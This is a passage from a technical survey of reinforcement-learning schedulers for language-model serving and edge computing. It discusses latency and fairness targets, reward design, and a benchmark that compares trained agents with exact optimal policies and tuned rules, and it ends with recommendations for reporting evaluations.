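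Part of the saving is unsurprising, because the two rules aim for high throughput rather than low cost. The targets are also lenient. Remote surgery, one of the paper's motivating applications, would need a far higher share of packets to arrive on time, which would leave the agents far fewer late packets to learn from.

### Targets for serving language models

Large language models produce answers one token at a time. Operators usually set one target for the time to first token and another for the time per output token, which is the average gap between the tokens that follow.

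*VelServe* (2026) points out that this average spreads one long pause over hundreds of short gaps. For example, 199 gaps of 30 milliseconds and one pause of 3 seconds average only 45 milliseconds. A 99th percentile pooled over everyone's tokens can similarly fail to show a few stalled answers among many smooth ones. *VelServe* instead applies the 99th percentile to each request, although even this would not reflect the single pause in the example.

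*PolyServe* (2025) gives every token a deadline. Token i is due at the first-token target plus i times the target per token. With targets of 1 second and 50 milliseconds, token 100 is due after 6 seconds, and a pause matters only if it makes a token late. *FairBatching* (2025) counts the requests that meet both usual targets, time to first token and time per token, because separate figures can look balanced while individual requests do badly. If 95% of requests meet each target, as few as 90% may meet both.

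The rewards of recent learned schedulers are less detailed. In *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service*, Sun and Ding (2026) train agents for a computing cluster that varies its power use to help stabilise the electricity grid. The reward subtracts weighted counts of late first tokens and late complete answers, adds a small bonus for each punctual answer, and penalises deviations from the requested power. It penalises a mid-answer pause only if the pause makes the whole answer late. In simulations, the cluster followed the power signal without compromising its latency targets. But the counts are sums over the whole cluster, so the agents could reduce them by neglecting a light user, as in the two-user example.

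*DolphinRouting* (Yuan, Yang and Fang, 2026) learns whether one GPU worker should both process the prompt and generate the answer, or whether another worker should process the prompt first. It groups requests by prompt length, reusable cached text and answer length, and learns one choice per group. The reward is the share of the group's requests that finish within an end-to-end time limit. A busy group's larger number of requests therefore gives it no extra weight in a quiet group's choice, but its own reward doesn't fall if its choice slows other groups down.

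An end-to-end limit also allows a slow start. With a limit of 30 seconds, an answer whose later tokens take 20 seconds could begin after 10 seconds. On a real cluster, the method still improved both usual measures compared with a length-based rule in NVIDIA's Dynamo software, cutting the 90th-percentile time to first token by 5.7–7.9% and the 90th-percentile time per token by 2.6–10.1%.

Other learned schedulers do not count missed targets. *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026) rewards agents for the number of tokens produced per second. An agent that minimised only the time between tokens could process one request at a time and leave the rest of the GPU idle. *End-to-End Latency-Minimizing and Load-Balanced Request Scheduling for Edge LLM Inference* (2026) bases its reward on latency, which is known only long after the decisions that caused it, so the training method redistributes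 the reward to those decisions.

Methods that do not rely on reinforcement learning protect individual customers more explicitly. *Cascade* (2026) sets separate targets for chat, coding and other classes of request, but still maximises the total number of requests that meet their targets. *FREESH* (2025) applies Jain's index to the number of tokens that each client receives on time. Its clients are groups of requests with similar answer lengths, so the index measures fairness between short and long answers rather than between customers.

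*Token Latency Fairness* (2026) bounds how much later each token can arrive than it would if the customer were alone on the system. If a token would take 40 milliseconds in isolation and the bound is 20, it must arrive within 60. A learned scheduler could count violations of this bound and use a separate multiplier for each customer, as Aygün and colleagues do for each flow, so that a heavy user's on-time tokens could not offset a light user's late ones.

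## How close do trained agents come to the best possible policy?

In Golla and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark, agents with a suitable reward came within about 10% of the lowest possible cost in a small simulated system. In three larger systems they ended 41% to 76% above it, and a simple rule beat most of them. The systems were all small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. Most studies compare an agent only with hand-written rules and other agents, which can't show how much better the policy could be.

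### Separating the reward from the learner

In the benchmark, one task arrives in each of 200 steps, and the agent sends it to a nearby server or to the cloud. The smallest system has two equal servers. Each takes 30 milliseconds for a task, plus 15 for every task already waiting. A critical task, due within 50 milliseconds, can therefore meet its deadline with at most one task ahead of it, while an analytics task, due within 90, can have up to four. Including background traffic, tasks arrive as fast as the servers can finish them, so queues build up unless the agent sends some tasks to the cloud. Tasks sent to the cloud in this system always miss their deadlines, so the agent has to choose which tasks will be late.

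The larger systems have three or four servers of different speeds, random background traffic and a cloud that sometimes meets the longer deadlines. Two of these systems have three task classes, with deadlines of 40, 70 and 110 milliseconds and weights of 10, 4 and 1. Golla and colleagues score every policy by the operator's cost, which is the total weight of the late tasks divided by the total number of tasks.

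Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. If V_t(s) is the lowest expected cost from step t to the end, starting in state s, then

V_t(s) = min over a of [g(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′)]

where g(s, a) is the expected cost of action a in this step, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows, and the cost after the last step is zero.

For example, suppose two tasks remain and the only nearby server has room for one. An analytics task arrives first. If it goes to the server, there is a 60% chance that it finishes before the second task arrives; otherwise, the second task will be late. If it goes to the cloud, it will be late, but the server will have room for the second task. The second task is equally likely to be critical (weight 10) or analytics (weight 2), so the average penalty if it is late is 6. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 6 =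 2.4 for using the server and 2 for using the cloud, so the cloud is better.

The same calculation with a reward's penalties gives the policy that a perfect learner of that reward would follow. In this benchmark, each on-time task earns a bonus of 1, which adds 1 to the effective penalty for every late task. The table omits a small charge for using the cloud.

| Penalties (critical, analytics) | Effective cost of a late task | Expected cost of using the server | Expected cost of using the cloud | Choice |
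| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 6 (class-blind) | 7, 7 | 2.8 | 7 | Server |
| 10, 2 (operator's weights) | 11, 3 | 2.8 | 3 | Server |
| 10.67, 1.33 (corrected for the bonus) | 11.67, 2.33 | 2.8 | 2.33 | Cloud |

Only the corrected penalties lead to the operator's preferred choice. If a perfect learner's policy is worse than the optimum, the shortfall comes from the reward, and any further shortfall in a trained agent comes from the training. The next table shows how much worse than the optimum perfect learners did in the full systems.

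| System | Number of states | Lowest possible cost | Class-blind | Operator's weights | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 servers, 2 classes | 32,400 | 0.261 | 95% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 servers, 2 classes | 291,600 | 0.090 | 65% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 servers, 3 classes | 437,400 | 0.084 | 116% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| 4 servers, 3 classes | 3,936,600 | 0.078 | 118% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Even with perfect training, an agent given a single penalty for all classes does 65% to 118% worse than the optimum, while one given the corrected penalties stays within 0.13% of it. The size of the single-penalty gap depends on how unequally the classes are weighted. When Golla and colleagues varied the weights in the smallest system, the gap was 17% if a late critical task was twice as bad as a late analytics task, and 589% if it was 50 times as bad.

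Solving the largest system took about 0.3 seconds, while training one agent took 73 seconds. But each additional server multiplies the number of queue states by nine, so ten servers and two classes would give more than a trillion states. Golla and colleagues suggest first testing a reward on a model with fewer servers.

### Trained agents in the smallest system

Golla and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for 100,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each reward. They converted every trained network into a table of its preferred action in each state and calculated its exact cost, so the scores contain no simulation noise.

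| Policy | Late critical tasks | Late analytics tasks | All late tasks | Cost above the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimum | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.9% | |
| PPO, corrected penalties | 2.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 9% |
| PPO, operator's weights | 2.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 11% |
| Reservation rule | 1.3% | 24.1% | 12.7% | 16% |
| DQN, operator's weights | 4.5% | 10.6% | 7.5% | 26% |
| PPO, class-blind | 11.3% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 117% |
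| Deadline rule | 11.7% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 123% |
| Shortest queue | 51.8% | 14.4% | 33.1% | 946% |

The class-blind PPO agent delivers a smaller share of all tasks late than the agent trained with the operator's weights (5.8% against 8.7%), but a larger share of critical tasks late (11.3% against 2.9%). Out of 1,000 tasks, half of them critical, the class-blind agent would deliver about 57 critical tasks and 1 analytics task late. The other agent would deliver about 15 critical and 72 analytics tasks late, which would cost the operator roughly half as much.

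The class-blind agent learned to optimize its reward fairly well. A policy that optimized that reward perfectly would still be 95% above the optimum, so imperfect training accounts for only 22 of the agent's 117 percentage points. For the agent trained with the operator's weights, imperfect training accounts for most of the 11% gap. Correcting the penalties made no statistically significant difference to the trained agents, because it can save only 1% here, which is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

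The reservation rule sends an analytics task to a nearby server only if a queue is empty, which keeps room for critical tasks. PPO with corrected penalties beat this rule in nine of ten seeds, while DQN with the operator's weights did so in only two. The third algorithm, A2C, trained poorly, and a better reward did not fix that. It ended 160% above the optimum with the class-blind penalty and 262% above it with the operator's weights.

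### Penalties that change during training

Golla and colleagues also tested PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty until a limit holds. They set the limit for late critical tasks at 2.1%, the optimal policy's rate. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 10% above the optimum, about the same as with fixed penalties, and it beat the reservation rule in every seed. However, it delivered 2.6% of critical tasks late on average, and only one of the ten seeds met the limit.

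The multiplier rose too slowly, from 10 to only 13.7 over about 100 updates. In the second half of training, 2.9% of critical tasks were still late, 0.8 percentage points above the limit. With the chosen step size of 1, an excess of that size adds only 0.008 to the multiplier per update. In the largest system, this agent was 68% above the optimum, and no seed met both of its limits. A designer without the exact solution would also have to guess which limits are achievable.

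A poor guess can undo the priorities between classes. Golla and colleagues rebuilt the adaptive penalties of the scheduler by Yamsani and Chenna Reddy, which increase whenever more than 5% of a class's recent tasks are late. In the smallest system, no policy can keep both classes at 5%. Dynamic programming shows that every policy satisfies

0.62 × (late share of critical tasks) + 0.38 × (late share of analytics tasks) ≥ 5.9%

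and two late shares of 5% would give only 5%. Both penalties therefore grew, but the analytics penalty grew faster in relative terms, from 2 to between 4.9 and 24.1. After adding the bonus, a late critical task counted only 1.5 to 2 times as much as a late analytics task, rather than five times.

The rebuilt versions ended 38% to 58% above the optimum. They did better than the class-blind agent but did not beat the reservation rule with any seed. The original paper gives no starting penalties, step size or averaging window, so Golla and colleagues chose their own. They also did not rebuild the paper's neural network. The test is therefore stronger evidence against setting unreachable targets than against the published scheduler as a whole.

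### Larger systems

In the larger systems, Golla and colleagues added a stronger rule that also restricts each class to certain servers, for example by sending analytics tasks only to the slow ones. The table shows how far each policy's cost is above the optimum.

| Policy | 3 servers, 2 classes | 3 servers, 3 classes | 4 servers, 3 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule with restricted servers | 31% | 31% | 21% |
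| Reservation rule | 57% | 89% | 32% |
| PPO, corrected penalties | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| PPO, operator's weights | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| PPO, class-blind | 137% | 243% | 286% |
| Deadline rule | 486% | 731% | 557% |

The rule with restricted servers beat every agent in the two systems with three classes. In the other system, it beat seven of the ten agents trained with each per-class reward. The rules had an advantage because Golla and colleagues tuned them on the exact model, while the agents learned only from rewards. An operator who can measure the servers' speeds would have a similar advantage.

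The agents learned which classes matter most but let too many critical tasks run late. In the largest system, 2.6% of critical tasks were late under PPO with either per-class reward, compared with 1.0% under the optimal policy. The critical class accounts for 81% to 89% of the gap in cost between PPO and the optimal policy.

Longer training did not help in the largest system. After two million steps, ten times the main training budget, PPO with the operator's weights was 102% above the optimum instead of 76%, and PPO with corrected penalties was 75% above it instead of 68%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

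This result applies to one algorithm from one software library, with little tuning. Golla and colleagues tried only three PPO settings in each larger system and kept the chosen one for the longer runs. Other settings or network designs might do better. In *CRAX*, a 2026 benchmark of constrained agents, a tighter limit on how far each PPO update can change the policy raised the rewards of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Iradukunda and colleagues found that four times more training did not close their DQN's gap in a wireless system with five users, but two standard changes to the algorithm did.

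More tuning isn't always enough either. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) describes a queue in which a language model predicts the class of each task. The paper tested 672 settings of deep Q-learning, but a simple priority rule still had a 60% to 70% smaller gap to the cost of a scheduler that knows the true classes.

The benchmark's systems are synthetic, with queues that follow a simple formula and no model of energy or data transmission. The agents also observe exact queue lengths, while a real scheduler may receive late or inaccurate ones. The percentages therefore may not hold in a deployed system.

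### Queueing networks with more training data

Dai and Gluzman (2020) came much closer to an optimum in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO to minimise the average number of jobs in a network, which is equivalent to using a total-latency reward. The first network they tested has two servers and three classes of job. One server handles two of the classes, and jobs from one of those then go to the other server.

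| Load (first server, second server) | Optimum | PPO | Best of four other policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.677 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 2.084 | 2.084 | 2.117 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 2.829 | 2.833 | 2.895 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 9.970 | 10.014 | 10.096 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 15.228 | 16.513 | 15.5 |

PPO was within 0.5% of the optimum at the first five loads, but 8% above it when both servers were busy, where simpler policies did better. At high load, delays depend on decisions made long before, so estimates of each decision's value are very noisy. Dai and Gluzman reduced the noise by discounting later costs and using the network's known transition probabilities. The average number of jobs in the system then fell to 15.353, within 1% of the optimum. In networks with 6 to 21 job classes, where they had no exact optimum for comparison, PPO left 3% to 10% fewer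 jobs in the system than the best of four other policies.

These agents had an easier objective than those of Golla and colleagues, with no deadlines and equal weight for every job. They also trained on far more data. The improved version trained for 500 million steps (200 rounds of 2.5 million), 250 times as many as the longest run in the offloading benchmark. That benchmark therefore doesn't rule out gains from much larger training runs.

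In *QGym*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested PPO on 20 queueing networks, with 5 million training steps each. Ordinary PPO failed to keep the queues stable in any of them. They report that PPO won 77% of its pairwise comparisons once they added a mask that stops servers from choosing empty queues. But in their tables it beat the best of four classical rules on only 4 of the 20 networks. In a model of a hospital with 497 beds, an average of about 23,000 patients were in the system under PPO, compared with 440 under the best rules.

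Wang and colleagues guard against such failures by using the neural network only while the total number of jobs is below a threshold. Above it, the system switches to the backpressure rule, which keeps queues stable whenever any policy can.

Agents trained for fairness also fall further short of the optimum as problems grow. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) extends the earlier work on sharing replacements among ageing machines. With exponential costs, the agent's fairness score was 0.5% below the optimum for two machines and 5.9% below it for five. Training one agent on all problem sizes at once reduced the gap for five machines to 3.6%.

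These percentages look smaller than those in the offloading benchmark partly because each step's reward is 1 minus the cost, which adds a constant of 20 to the discounted total. Without this constant, the agent's fairness-weighted cost for five machines is 7.04, which is 13% more than the optimum of 6.23.

### What to report

An evaluation should give the late share for each class or user, since the overall share favoured the wrong agent in the offloading benchmark. If there is a limit, the evaluation should also give the number of training runs that met it. Nine of the ten PPO-Lagrangian agents broke the 2.1% limit, even though their average of 2.6% was close to it.

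A trained agent should also be compared with a strong rule that has been tuned as carefully. In the largest offloading system, PPO with the operator's weights easily beat the deadline rule and the class-blind agent, but the reservation rule and the rule with restricted servers both came much closer to the optimum than PPO did. Without those two stronger rules in the comparison, PPO would have looked like a success.

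Results also need several seeds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". In *CRAX*, the margin of error of the final score across eight tasks was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and more seeds reduced it little. Three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree.

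The spread between seeds can matter as much as the mean. In wireless tests by Iradukunda and colleagues, the DQN and a simple method that stores values in a table had statistically indistinguishable average data rates, but the DQN's standard deviation across seeds was about 24 times as large. An operator who trains and deploys only one DQN agent therefore risks getting one that performs below the average.

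Studies that make many comparisons need to correct for chance findings. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 54%. Golla and colleagues corrected for this in their 15 comparisons of rewards in the smallest system.

Finally, testing at a single load can give a misleading ranking of rules. *Lag* (2026) compares rules for assigning arriving requests to reusable resources and scores each one as a percentage of an upper bound. In one test case, at a load of 0.1, a greedy rule that takes the best immediate match scored 98%, while the Whittle rule, which also accounts for the future value of each resource, scored 79%. At a load of 0.9, the greedy rule scored 77% and the Whittle rule 83%.

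Policies should also be tested under conditions they were not built for. Golla and colleagues changed the smallest system in five ways, such as slowing the servers or adding background traffic, and compared each policy with the new optimum. Without retraining, PPO with the operator's weights was 6% to 27% above the new optimum, and the reservation rule was 6% to 16% above it. The policy that had been optimal before the change was as much as 23% above it, with the worst result under heavier background traffic, where the reservation rule was only 6% above.
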